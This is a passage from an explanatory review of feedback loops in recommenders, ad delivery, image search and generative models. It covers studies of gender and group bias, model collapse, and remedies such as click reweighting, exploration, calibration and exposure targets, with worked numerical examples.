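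The same year, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published *Discrimination through Optimization*, which found much larger gaps on Facebook. With identical targeting, the audience for their adverts for lumber industry jobs was 90% male, while the audience for their adverts for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female. Adverts with small budgets also reached a higher proportion of men, as one would expect if showing adverts to women costs more.

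Ali and colleagues then tested whether viewers' reactions to the pictures were responsible. They made the images almost completely transparent, so people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Facebook kept delivering stereotypically male images mostly to men and stereotypically female ones mostly to women. People could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's system must have predicted the audience from the image itself. Such predictions presumably rest on how people reacted to earlier adverts, so past behaviour could affect who hears about a new job.

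### Separating qualifications from gender

Adverts for lumber jobs might reach more men because more men are qualified for them. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann controlled for this by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of women and men. One pair was delivery jobs at Domino's, where almost all drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half of the workers are women. If qualifications determined who saw the adverts, both should have reached about the same mix of women and men.

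On Facebook, the Instacart advert reached a larger share of women than the Domino's advert. Imana and colleagues found a similar skew for pairs of software and sales jobs, but not on LinkedIn. Running both adverts at the same time also controlled for price, because they faced the same competition for women's attention. However, the pairs were not perfectly matched. Women may like Instacart more than Domino's, so this method rules out differences in qualifications more convincingly than differences in interest.

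Later audits suggest that the problem extended beyond the United States. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness advertised jobs to British adults on Facebook without targeting by gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the advert for nursery nurses. The group later ran similar tests elsewhere in Europe, and equality bodies in France and the Netherlands have since ruled on such evidence. The tests used heavily stereotyped jobs and did not pair jobs with similar qualifications, so they show how large the gaps can become but not what causes them.

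All of these audits count who sees an advert. They don't measure how many women would have applied or been hired, which also depends on whether women hear about the same jobs elsewhere.

### Image search and what people believe

The best evidence that exposure changes beliefs comes from image search. In *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms* (2022), Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main languages of 37 countries. The results showed a higher share of men for countries with more gender inequality. This correlation does not show whether the inequality caused the difference in results or the other way around.

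They therefore ran experiments with nearly 400 Americans. Participants first judged who was likely to work in four obscure occupations, such as peruker (wig-maker) and lapidary (gem-cutter), and tended to imagine men. They then saw what they took to be search results for each occupation. Some saw about 90% men, as in the results from the more unequal countries, and others saw equal numbers of women and men.

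People who saw pictures of mostly men kept their original assumption about the job, while those who saw an even split of men and women abandoned it and became more likely to pick a woman when choosing between two candidates. Such an effect is easier to produce with unfamiliar occupations, because participants know nothing that contradicts the pictures. A few pictures would probably do less to change someone's idea of a nurse.

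*Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, 2024) compared more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and IMDb with billions of words of online text, covering 3,495 occupations and social roles. Gender associations were stronger in the images, which also under-represented women compared with American census data. In an experiment, 450 people looked up occupations through either Google's image search or its text-based news search, while a control group searched for unrelated things. Those who had searched for images of occupations associated them more strongly with one gender, and the difference was still detectable three days later.

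Guilbeault and colleagues extended this work to age in *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (2025). In about 1.4 million online images and videos, women looked younger than men in the same occupations, especially well-paid and prestigious ones, although census data showed no general age gap between working women and men. In an experiment with 459 people, participants who had looked at pictures of women in an occupation guessed a lower average age for it than a control group did, and those who had looked at pictures of men guessed a higher one. The pictures also affected the age participants considered ideal for a new recruit. Showing equal numbers of women and men in search results would therefore not remove every stereotype.

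### Whether systems only reflect demand

Platforms can argue that they give people what they want. This objection is hard to answer for the active accounts on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube Shorts, because those accounts liked the sexist videos. Interest in such content is also real. Baker and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 23% of boys aged 15 and 16 said they knew "a lot" about the manosphere influencer Andrew Tate, compared with 11% of girls.

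Nobody used the Plan and Guardian accounts to ask for such videos, but other users' demand might explain why the accounts received them. Suppose 20% of teenage boys watch sexist videos to the end and 80% skip them. If a platform knows only that a new user is a teenage boy, it may show him such a video even though he will probably skip it. The platform would then be recommending to boys in general what only a minority of them want. If he watches the video out of curiosity, the platform will record an interest that he may not have.

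Job adverts provide the clearest evidence against the objection that delivery only reflects users' own interests. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, women clicked on the advert more often than men but were shown it less, because of other advertisers' demand for women's attention. The gaps that Ali and Imana measured fit the objection better, since women may click less on adverts for jobs in lumber or at Domino's. Even so, clicks are a poor measure of what each woman wants, because the system averages over people and has learned from a labour market in which women and men already do different work.

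In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson found that people rated image search results more highly when they matched the stereotype of an occupation. A search engine that satisfies its users may therefore end up showing stereotyped results. But if seeing those results also changes what people believe, then earlier results partly shape later demand, and that demand can't serve as an independent baseline.

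A platform could measure how much users' demand explains the gender stereotypes in their feeds. It would hide gender from the ranking for a random half of new accounts, ask all the new users what they want to see, and compare the feeds in each group with the answers. If boys who say they dislike sexist videos get fewer of them when the ranking can't use gender, then demand alone doesn't explain how many the original ranking shows them.

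### Whether the loop is closed

The feed audits used test accounts, so they cannot measure whether exposure changes people's beliefs. The table lists the available evidence for each step.

| System | Exposure changes belief | Belief changes behaviour | Behaviour returns as training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds | Children report effects, but the audits tested none | Self-reports only | Likes changed the same account's feed; effects on other users untested |
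| Job adverts | Untested in these studies | Untested in these studies | Likely, because predicted clicks depend on past clicks |
| Image search | Yes, in randomised experiments | Yes, for hypothetical hiring choices | Plausible, because people prefer stereotyped results, but untested |

In a Plan International UK survey of 1,440 children aged 7 to 17, 32% of girls and 23% of boys said online content had stopped them acting, dressing or behaving as they wanted. The survey can't separate the effect of recommended videos from that of posts by friends, or show whether the children would have behaved differently without that content.

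Job adverts may help keep a workforce mostly male without changing anyone's beliefs, because if fewer women see an advert, fewer women apply. Showing the advert to fewer women would not by itself lower the predicted click rate for women, since the model can estimate a rate from fewer views. The prediction would become more biased only if women lost interest in jobs they rarely saw advertised, or if the model had too few views to detect their interest.

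Experiments give a rough estimate of the loop's strength in image search. Kay and colleagues found that about 7% of a person's opinion about how many women work in an occupation came from the search results they had just seen. If the results overstate the share of men by 10 percentage points, people's estimates shift by 0.7 points. Even if clicks followed beliefs exactly and later results followed clicks exactly, the multiplier would be only 0.07, and the distortion would settle at about 10.8 points.

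A loop this weak would add little to the stereotype already in the results. However, the 7% comes from a single brief exposure, and years of similar pictures in search results, feeds and adverts could have a much larger effect. A search engine could test this by showing a random group of users balanced results for many occupations over several months. It could then survey their beliefs, and train one copy of the ranking model on their clicks and another on everyone else's. If the second copy's top results were more stereotyped than the first's, users' behaviour would have carried the stereotype into the next model.

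## Checking loops that pass through generative models

A ranking system gets new training data only when people react to its output, whereas the text, images or labels from a generative model can themselves become training data. Someone publishes the model's output, a company collects it from the web, and engineers train a new model on it as if people had made it. In the five-part classification this is a model loop, but here the system writes records as well as influencing which ones enter the data. If one company's model produces the output and another company collects it, both may fail to notice the loop.

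Parts of this chain are easy to observe. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) mentions unrealistic AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks that came to dominate image searches for the real birds. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that Google researchers watermarked their system's translations to avoid training on them later. It is harder to show that such output has changed a later model's bias, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers build the loop themselves.

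### How far bias can build up

Taori and Hashimoto consider a service that tags photos. In every round, the training data grow by m photos that people tagged and k photos that the current model tagged, and engineers then retrain the model. Let δ (delta) be the most by which a new model's bias can differ from the bias in its own training data. If δ doesn't grow as the data set grows, the model's bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

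(m + k)/m × δ

Let B be the limit on the model's excess bias after many rounds. People's tags have no excess bias, so the excess in the data is at most B × k/(m + k), and training adds at most δ. Solving B = B × k/(m + k) + δ gives B = δ(m + k)/m. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new tags and 5δ if it supplies 80%. If people supply no tags, there is no limit.

Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses its answers. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's examples, a data set of female health workers contains twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likeliest tag calls everyone a nurse and is right 67% of the time. A model that samples faithfully calls a random two thirds of them nurses and is right only 56% of the time, but it keeps the data's two-to-one ratio. A company that selects models by accuracy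 would therefore choose the one that makes the loop worse. Faithful sampling also preserves any bias already in the human data.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this on photos of activities in which women were 70% of the people shown. The first model tagged 90% of them as female, so δ was about 20 percentage points and the formula gave no guarantee. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new tags and 95% when it supplied half. Tags for activities with mostly men became more male. Most of the rise from 70% to 97%, 20 of the 27 points, was bias that the first model added before any of its tags had entered the data. The loop added the other 7 points.

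In another test, a small language model completed sentences for 13 rounds. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the model searched for the most likely completion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with search, so a loop can also make a harmful trait less common.

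### When groups disappear from generated data

Even faithful sampling can lose rare cases by chance. If a model shows a certain group in 1% of its images, a set of 100 images has a 37% chance of not including that group at all. A new model trained only on a set without the group cannot learn to depict it. Model collapse is the gradual loss of rare cases, and eventually of quality, when models train on earlier models' output.

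Wyllie and colleagues studied how training models on earlier models' outputs affects minority groups. They trained chains of image generators, each on the output of the one before, and chains of classifiers, each on labels from the one before. They used four main measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | How often each group gets the favourable prediction | 60% of men and 45% of women: 0.15 |
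| Equalised odds difference | True positive rates and false positive rates, whichever differ more between groups | Gaps of 0.10 and 0.04: 0.10 |
| Accuracy gap | The best-served and worst-served groups | 90% and 82%: 0.08 |
| Representation | A group's share of 1,000 generated images | 200 images: 20% |

On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the share of generated images showing the minoritised gender eventually fell to 0%. A classifier assigned the gender labels, and the images had already deteriorated badly, so the 0% may partly reflect poor image quality. Collapse did not always favour the majority. In a test with coloured digits, the two artificial groups ended up about equally common. On FairFace, which has a more even mix of races and genders, the balance between groups stayed stable even as the images deteriorated.

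A company could easily miss such a decline. When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against labels produced by the previous one, accuracy was almost 100% and the equalised odds difference was zero. An assessor therefore needs test data that people labelled and that contains no generated content.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test on text. They trained a small language model on 27,752 biographies covering 28 occupations, then had it write new biographies for five rounds of further training. For each occupation, they compared how often the model recognised the occupation in men's biographies and in women's. The table shows the typical gap in percentage points. The gap was 13.2 before any generated text entered the data.

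| Training data | Same model trained further each round | Fresh copy trained each round |
|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | – |
| Human openings that the model completed | 19.4 | 17.9 |
| Biographies the model wrote from examples | 13.5 | 18.9 |

The first row matters most because it shows that repeated training on human text did not widen the gap. The gap may have fallen from 18.8 in the second round to 13.5 only because the model became worse at recognising everyone's occupation. By the fifth round, it scored 25% on a general knowledge test, about what guessing would achieve.

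Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness declines before general quality does. Their evidence for this order is weaker, because knowledge scores fell in every setting, even with human text alone, where they dropped from 42% to 35%. The results are also noisy. In one setting, the gap for nurses jumped between 8 and 49 points from round to round.

### Whether decline is inevitable

Results are worst in chains where generated data completely replace human data. Wyllie et al. found that an even mix of human and generated data greatly slowed the collapse. Proskurina et al. cite work by Gerstgrasser et al. and Kazdan et al. showing that keeping enough human data can prevent or weaken the collapse. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, any steady supply of human labels likewise puts a limit on the bias.

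Human data can stop bias from running away, but the limit can still be high. The female share reached 95% even though half of the new photo tags came from people. The gap also widened in the biographies with human openings, where people had written about half of the text.

Filtering is another common reply, but the effect depends on what the filter keeps. Imagine a model that writes equally often in two styles, A and B, and that 70% of raters prefer A. A company generates texts in pairs, asks a random rater to choose the better one and trains the next model on the winners. Style A's share a then changes like this:

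next a = a² + 2a(1 − a) × 0.7

Style A's share rises from 50% to 60%, 70% and 78% over three rounds, then approaches 100%, although 30% of raters prefer style B. Repeated selection removes the minority's preferred style even though each choice reflects a real person's taste. If half of each round's training texts are instead newly written by people and split evenly between the styles, A's share settles at about 60%.

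A company can also rebalance its training data. Wyllie and colleagues drew about a quarter more examples than each training step needed, then tried to fill equal quotas for every combination of group and label. This usually reduced unfairness, but rebalancing works only while the minority is still in the data. It did not help the FairFace classifiers, because the generator produced too few usable images of people who weren't white.

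### People who adopt a model's bias

All these calculations treat new human data as independent of the model. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this assumption for people's judgements. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

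Noise in the answers explains much of this increase. When the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "sad", its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it called every set sad. As with the nurses, when the pictures don't help predict the label, the network is right most often if it always chooses the more common one.

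New participants then judged faces, saw another answer and could change their own. The researchers varied where the answers came from and what participants believed about them.

| Source of the answers | Believed source | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Chose "sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61% |
| AI | Human | 17% | 55% |
| Human | AI | 32% | 55% |
| Human | Human | 11% | No significant increase |

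People made the judgements in the last column before seeing the other answer, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. Those who knowingly used the AI chose "sad" 56% of the time on average, up from 50% beforehand. The original three-point bias had produced a bias of about six points in other people, a multiplier of roughly 2. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have doubled again.

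In another experiment, the popular image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time when prompted for photos of a financial manager. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups. They did this before and after seeing such images. They picked white men 32% of the time before and 38% after, and women 46% of the time before and 42% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

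This agrees with the experiments on image search and gender beliefs, but it doesn't show that generated images influence people more than equally skewed photographs would. The researchers also don't know how long the effect lasts. Algorithms can also improve people's judgements, as in a task about moving dots where people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

If people absorb some of a model's bias, the limit on the loop rises. Suppose they adopt a fraction c of it and then supply the new human data. Solving the earlier equation again gives a limit of

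(m + k)/(m(1 − c)) × δ

People moved about 42% of the way towards the AI's bias in the face task and about 11% of the way in the task with financial managers. With equal amounts of human and generated data, these figures raise the limit from 2δ to 3.4δ for the face task and 2.2δ for the financial managers task. This is a rough illustration, because it assumes that the effect lasts and that everyone who supplies data has seen the model's output.

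### Recommenders built on language models

Companies can also use language models inside a recommender. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) reviews 116 studies in which these models write user profiles, rank items, explain recommendations, run the whole process or generate artificial interactions. Artificial interactions shorten the feedback loop most. In one method, a language model reads a user's history and chooses between two items that have no recorded interactions, and its choice is added to the training data as if the user had made it.

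*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) presents generating interactions with a language model as an opportunity, because it could give unknown items, such as a folk song with no plays, a start. But if the model infers that a user is a woman and generates romance film choices for her, the log will contain choices she never made. An assessor can check for this by submitting the same history with and without a sentence stating the user's gender. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) uses this method to isolate the effect of a single demographic sentence.

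Park and colleagues also simulated repeated retraining and report that language models can amplify popularity bias and gradually produce self-reinforcing patterns of exposure. By default, their simulated users accept everything the system recommends, which exaggerates the feedback loop. The simulation can also mix in users' real choices, and those runs better reflect a live service.

*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) found that on MovieLens, language models usually showed less popularity bias than collaborative filtering but were also less accurate. Instructing them to avoid mainstream blockbusters made them favour less popular films. *SPRec* (2024) warns that a common method of tuning these models to users' preferences makes them favour items that already get frequent exposure. An assessor should therefore test the tuned model that the company uses.

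A recommender may also favour items because a language model wrote their descriptions. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models choosing between descriptions of products or academic papers mostly picked text by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over human text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis, found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. One company's recommender could therefore favour text from another company's chatbot, and a musician who writes her own song descriptions could lose exposure to one who uses a chatbot. Stoecker and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of bias grew as recommenders learned from AI-generated content. The machine-written text may sometimes be clearer, so an assessor should compare the model's choices with people's choices between the same descriptions.

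There is less evidence on whether generated text narrows the range of opinions. Proskurina and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which repeated training on synthetic text reduced the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings, but people can express many opinions in similar language. A direct test could use the earlier example of a town where 70% support a cycle lane and 30% oppose it. Researchers would train successive models on a mixture of residents' comments and generated ones, then ask each model for 1,000 new comments. About 300 of these would oppose the lane if the model reproduced the residents' split, and none would if it always chose the most likely view.

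### Evidence from deployed systems

These experiments don't show that generated content is already entrenching stereotypes across the web. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are in circulation. That makes a loop plausible, but the estimate doesn't cover how many of those images enter training sets or how many are filtered out by companies. Audits by campaign groups, such as ActionAid's test of Instagram, document what a feed recommends to an account. They aren't evidence for this loop because they did not trace generated content into a later model.

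A company could test for a feedback loop through generative models by recording where its training data came from and training two copies of its next model, one with the generated material and one with the same amount of human-made material. If the first copy is more biased on test data that people labelled, the generated material caused the difference. Repeating the comparison over several generations of the model would show whether the difference is growing.

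## Choosing and testing a way to weaken the loop

A company can weaken a feedback loop by changing the training data, the training method, the order of the finished list or the goal of the ranking. The right choice depends on which loop the company has.

| Where the remedy acts | Remedy | Loop it mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Weighting clicks by the inverse of their chance of being shown | Model loop |
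| Model | Limits on group error, or training for the worst-served group | Sampling loop among users |
| Ranking | Exploration | Model loop |
| Ranking | Calibration to each user's mix of tastes | Feature loop |
| Ranking | Exposure targets | Sampling loop among creators |
| Objective | Stated preferences | Outcome loop |
| Objective | Quality signals | Model loop |
| Objective | Approval across opposed groups | Individual loop, if divisive posts harden opinions |

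### Weighting clicks by their chance of being shown

Suppose a music service has 1,000 listeners. It shows a pop song to a random 800 of them, and 80 click. It shows a folk song to a random 50, and 10 click. The raw log has eight times as many clicks on the pop song. Inverse-probability weighting divides each click by the probability that the service showed the song to that listener, so a click on the pop song counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and a click on the folk song counts as 1/0.05 = 20. The weighted totals are 100 and 200, which estimate how many people would have clicked on each song if everyone had seen both. The correction to the police urn uses the same idea.

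Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied such weights to matrix factorisation, comparing a recommendation to a treatment that only some patients receive. They also used the weights to evaluate models. In one test, they revealed about 5% of a complete table of film ratings, in a pattern that copied real users' habits, and compared two flawed sets of predictions. The true average errors were 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. An unweighted average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. The weighted averages matched the true values.

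The weighting method requires every item to have some chance of being shown. If a service always displays its ten highest-scoring songs, each song's chance is either 1 or 0, and the weights can't correct anything. The company also has to know these chances, which it can log if it picks songs partly at random but has to estimate if users find songs for themselves. Weights that include the chance that a listener noticed the song's position can also weaken an outcome loop.

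### When the weights become very large

If the service shows the folk song with a probability of only 0.1%, each click counts as 1,000. The correct total is still 200 if a fifth of listeners would click, but the estimate has an 82% chance of being 0 and is otherwise at least 1,000. Its standard deviation is about 450, compared with about 60 at a probability of 5%.

A common response is to cap the weights. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) suggests a cap between 20 and 100. With a cap of 50, the estimate for the rarely shown folk song averages 10 instead of 200. The cap makes the estimate steadier, but it brings back most of the bias against the songs that most need the correction. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) adjusts the weights of all items more gently, but it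 calculates them from popularity, which may reflect an item's quality as well as its past exposure.

Schnabel and colleagues also tested dividing by the sum of the weights. Suppose the service happens to show the first folk song to 60 listeners instead of 50, and 12 click. The ordinary estimate rises to 12 × 20 = 240 clicks per 1,000 listeners. The weights of everyone who saw the song add up to 60 × 20 = 1,200, so the adjusted estimate is 240/1,200 = 20%, or 200 clicks per 1,000. The adjusted estimate often varies less than the ordinary one but has a small bias.

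Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts clicks and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. If the model predicts that 15% of listeners will click on the folk song, the predicted total is 150 clicks from all 1,000 listeners and 7.5 from the 50 who saw it. Those 50 clicked 10 times, so the estimate is 150 + (10 − 7.5)/0.05 = 200. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. But *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026), a general statistical study, finds that the method also suffers from extreme weights and makes the problem worse when the groups being compared overlap poorly. A service that shows folk music almost only to folk fans would have this problem if it tried to estimate how football fans would react.

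### Protecting the worst-served group in training

Instead of minimising the average error, engineers can limit the difference in error between groups, or choose the model whose largest group error is lowest:

minimise max(error of group A, error of group B)

In the earlier example of a model that predicts one number for everyone, minimising the average error gave errors of 0.09 for the 70% majority and 0.49 for the minority. Minimising the larger of the two groups' errors instead gives a prediction of 0.5, with an error of 0.25 for each group. The average error rises from 0.21 to 0.25, and the majority's error almost triples. But the minority no longer has more reason to leave than the majority, so the majority's share here stays at 70% instead of growing to 100%.

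The conflict is this severe only because the model has to give everyone the same answer. A model that can distinguish the two tastes could serve both groups well, so a company should first check whether more data about the minority or a more flexible model would solve the problem.

A limit on the difference in error between groups can also backfire, because a model can meet it by serving the majority worse without serving the minority any better. Both methods require knowing who belongs to which group. The method that Hashimoto and colleagues tested on autocomplete doesn't require this, because it emphasises the worst predictions regardless of group. However, predictions for bots and people who click at random are also bad, and may receive much of the emphasis.

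### Exploration

Exploration gives unfamiliar items a chance of being shown. A service might fill 1% of its slots with randomly chosen videos and log the probability of each choice. If it fills 10 million slots a day and has 100,000 videos, each video gets about one random showing a day. A video that 5% of viewers would click on gets its first click after about 20 days, and measuring its click rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 days. If folk fans are a fifth of users, measuring the click rate among them alone takes five times as long. The service can learn faster by exploring the videos and groups for which its model's predictions are most uncertain.

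Exploration may also weaken an individual loop. De Pasquale and colleagues adapted the earlier simulation so that the platform recommends 1 to users with opinions above 0.5 and 0 to everyone else. Replacing some of these recommendations with random ones reduced polarisation but also reduced engagement.

Random recommendations may help only modestly. If a fifth of recommendations are random, users above 0.5 receive an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and users below 0.5 receive an average of 0.1. Two groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 would still drift to about 0.9 and 0.1, unless a run of contrary recommendations moved some users past 0.5. De Pasquale and colleagues prefer to make diversity a condition of the ranking, because the system can then select items that offer a new viewpoint but suit the user in other ways.

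### Calibration to each user's tastes

Suppose a user's history is 70% football and 30% folk music. The model predicts a 12% chance of a click for each football video and 10% for each folk video. Ranking by predicted clicks fills all ten places with football. Her history then shifts towards football, which is a feature loop. Calibration chooses a list whose mix resembles her history by maximising

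(1 − w) × total relevance − w × KL(history‖list)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used earlier to compare genres, and w sets the strength of the calibration. A fully calibrated list has seven football videos and three folk videos. The expected number of clicks falls 5%, from 1.20 to 1.14.

Calibration preserves whatever is in the history, including the effects of earlier recommendations. For the folk fans surveyed earlier, calibrating to their history would keep folk music at 35%, even though they wanted 60%. A company can reduce this problem by calibrating to what users say they want instead.

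### Exposure targets

An exposure target guarantees creators a minimum number of recommendations, so that fewer of them give up. The example described earlier from De Pasquale and colleagues, with two groups of 100 users and one of 10, also includes a creator whom almost nobody likes. Suppose the platform makes one recommendation to each of the 210 users. It wants to give 30 of these recommendations to the small group's favourite, a niche creator, which would be enough to make her likely to stay. The table compares two ways of doing this, using the example's relevance scores.

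| Rule | Niche creator | Unpopular creator | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 10 | 0 | 189 |
| At least 30 recommendations each | 30 | 30 | 152 |
| Minimum in proportion to relevance | 30 | about 0.5 | 179 |

The last row shows what De Pasquale and colleagues call an opportunity target. The niche creator's relevance scores add up to 59 across all users and the unpopular creator's to 1, so a proportional rule that guarantees the niche creator 30 recommendations gives the unpopular creator only half of one. This reduces total relevance by 5% instead of 20%. An equal minimum may still be worth the greater loss if the unpopular creator is the only source of some viewpoint, or would improve with an audience.

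De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a platform's overall performance in the long run. In this example, however, the extra 20 recommendations reduce relevance for users in one large group by 10 points every round, while losing the niche creator would reduce it for the small group by 7. The target therefore slightly lowers total relevance, so the reason to adopt it is fairness to the small group.

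A platform can also spread a target over time. Suppose women musicians should get 300 of the next 1,000 slots. After 400 slots they should have had 120, but they have had only 90. The system adds a bonus to their scores in proportion to the shortfall of 30, and the bonus disappears once they catch up. Moving male artists down a fixed number of places doesn't adjust in this way. The platform can also wait for times when many listeners who like these musicians are online, so that meeting the target reduces relevance less. It should count attention instead of slots, because otherwise it could meet the target by putting women at the bottom of the list.

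### Changing what the ranking rewards

The remedies so far mostly leave clicks as the measure of success. A service could also ask a sample of users whether they want more videos like the one they just saw, train a model to predict their answers, and add its prediction to the ranking score. A video that people watch only because it started automatically would then lose its advantage, which would weaken the outcome loop.

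Surveys produce far less data than clicks, and people who answer may differ from those who don't. De Pasquale and colleagues note that sparse data and delayed feedback also make it hard to optimise for long-term satisfaction. Using stated preferences can also narrow a feed. Milli and colleagues found that their preference-based feed removed tweets from the other political side.

Quality signals are judgements that don't grow with exposure, such as ratings by people who cannot see how popular an item is. Stoecker and colleagues point out that a loop that amplifies popularity can be useful if it brings a good item to more people. But it is hard to tell whether an item is popular because it is good or because the system promoted it. Independent ratings help, but they cost money, and if nine in ten raters dislike folk music, the quality score will reproduce the majority's taste.

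Ranking posts by approval across opposed groups favors posts that both sides like. In the town with 70 supporters and 30 opponents of a cycle lane, a third post might propose a safer junction.

| Post | Supporters who like it | Opponents who like it | Average approval | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the lane | 10% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Attacks the lane | 0% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Proposes a safer junction | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

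Ranking by average approval puts the majority's post first, while ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval rates puts the post about the junction first. Using the lower rate stops a majority from winning by numbers alone and removes the reward for provoking the other side. But it gives the minority's post a score of zero. A woman's post about harassment could likewise rank low if many men disliked it, so this rule is better suited to reducing hostility than to giving minority views more exposure.

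### Whether the gains last

In their review, Stoecker and colleagues found 24 studies with repeated model updates, 22 of which concerned recommenders. Seventeen studies changed the training, three the output and two the data, while two added a separate component. Thirteen measured only performance, such as click rates, four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. Ten of the 24 included live users, but only three of those measured fairness. Companies therefore have some evidence about which remedies preserve clicks, but very little about which ones help disadvantaged groups over time. The review may have missed relevant work because it searched only two databases and one preprint archive.

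Holzleitner and colleagues tested two re-ranking methods, calibration and xQuAD, over 50 retrainings on four data sets. Calibration matches recommendations to the mix of popular and obscure items in each user's history. xQuAD promotes items outside the most popular group, which they defined as the smallest set of items that accounts for 80% of interactions. They varied the weight of each method from 0.2 to 0.8.

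On MovieLens 1M, both methods reduced popularity bias throughout the simulation, but the effect was noticeable only at weights of 0.6 and 0.8. On Epinions, a much sparser product dataset, the effects were often small even at these weights. Under one algorithm, the gap in performance between popular and unpopular items could widen over time. The accuracy results cover only the unmodified algorithms, so it is unclear how such high weights affect accuracy.

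Holzleitner and colleagues conclude that well-configured remedies can have a lasting effect. But in their simulation, the system re-ranked its lists after every retraining. The gains lasted while the remedy was in use, and the researchers did not test what would happen if a company switched it off. In the experiment with male artists, the retrained model began to recommend more women by itself, which suggests that some remedies change the data enough that a weaker remedy may be enough later.

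The simulation also measured fairness between popular and unpopular items, so it doesn't show whether women or minority users would benefit. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of a majority-male network that recommends new contacts. In that simulation, fairness remedies improved the overall result, but minority groups remained disadvantaged in the long run.

### Whether users accept debiased recommendations

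People may dislike the recommendations a remedy produces. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a system that represents each user's Facebook likes as a list of numbers and uses it to suggest university subjects. To debias the system, they calculated the direction in which women's average list differed from men's and removed that direction from every user's list. More than 200 students tried the recommendations and on average preferred the original, biased system.

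Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, found problems with this comparison. The biased model seemed to have learned from one gender at a time, so it had less data. The debiased model also ignored how popular each subject was, so students may have missed the popular subjects rather than the stereotyped ones.

They repeated the study with 800 German-speaking participants and adult education courses, using models that differed only in how they treated gender. In training, their model learned how much each course appealed to women or men in general, separately from individual taste. The debiased version left this gender term out. In a test on existing data, this reduced the average difference between women's and men's rankings of a course from 3.8 places to 1.4, with almost no loss of accuracy.

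Each participant made ten choices between courses and rated five recommendations. Half first read a short explanation of gender bias. Among the 762 people in the final analysis, women rated the biased recommendations significantly higher, while men showed no significant preference. The explanation had no significant effect.

Women were about half of the participants but 74% of the people in the training data. The biased model may have served them better because they were the majority in that data, or women may have preferred more stereotyped courses for other reasons. The study can't separate these explanations, so Krause and colleagues suggest training one model mostly on women's choices and another mostly on men's.

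The result gives reason to expect that debiasing will lower satisfaction somewhat, though it may not drive users away. Participants were not significantly less willing to use the debiased system again or recommend it to friends. The courses, which included vegan baking, were also not job-specific, and women might judge a list of careers differently.

A company that looks only at average satisfaction may reject a remedy because its largest group of users is less satisfied. If women make up 74% of users and their ratings fall by 0.4 points while men's rise by 0.1, the average falls by 0.27. Reporting the groups separately would reveal the men's gain. But the company can't rely on satisfaction alone to decide whether to remove a stereotype, because earlier stereotypes may have partly shaped people's preferences. It has to decide how much satisfaction to give up, and the answer may differ between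 job adverts and hobby courses.

### What users can change by acting together

Some users try to correct the loop themselves by liking or sharing posts they think the algorithm suppresses. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds.

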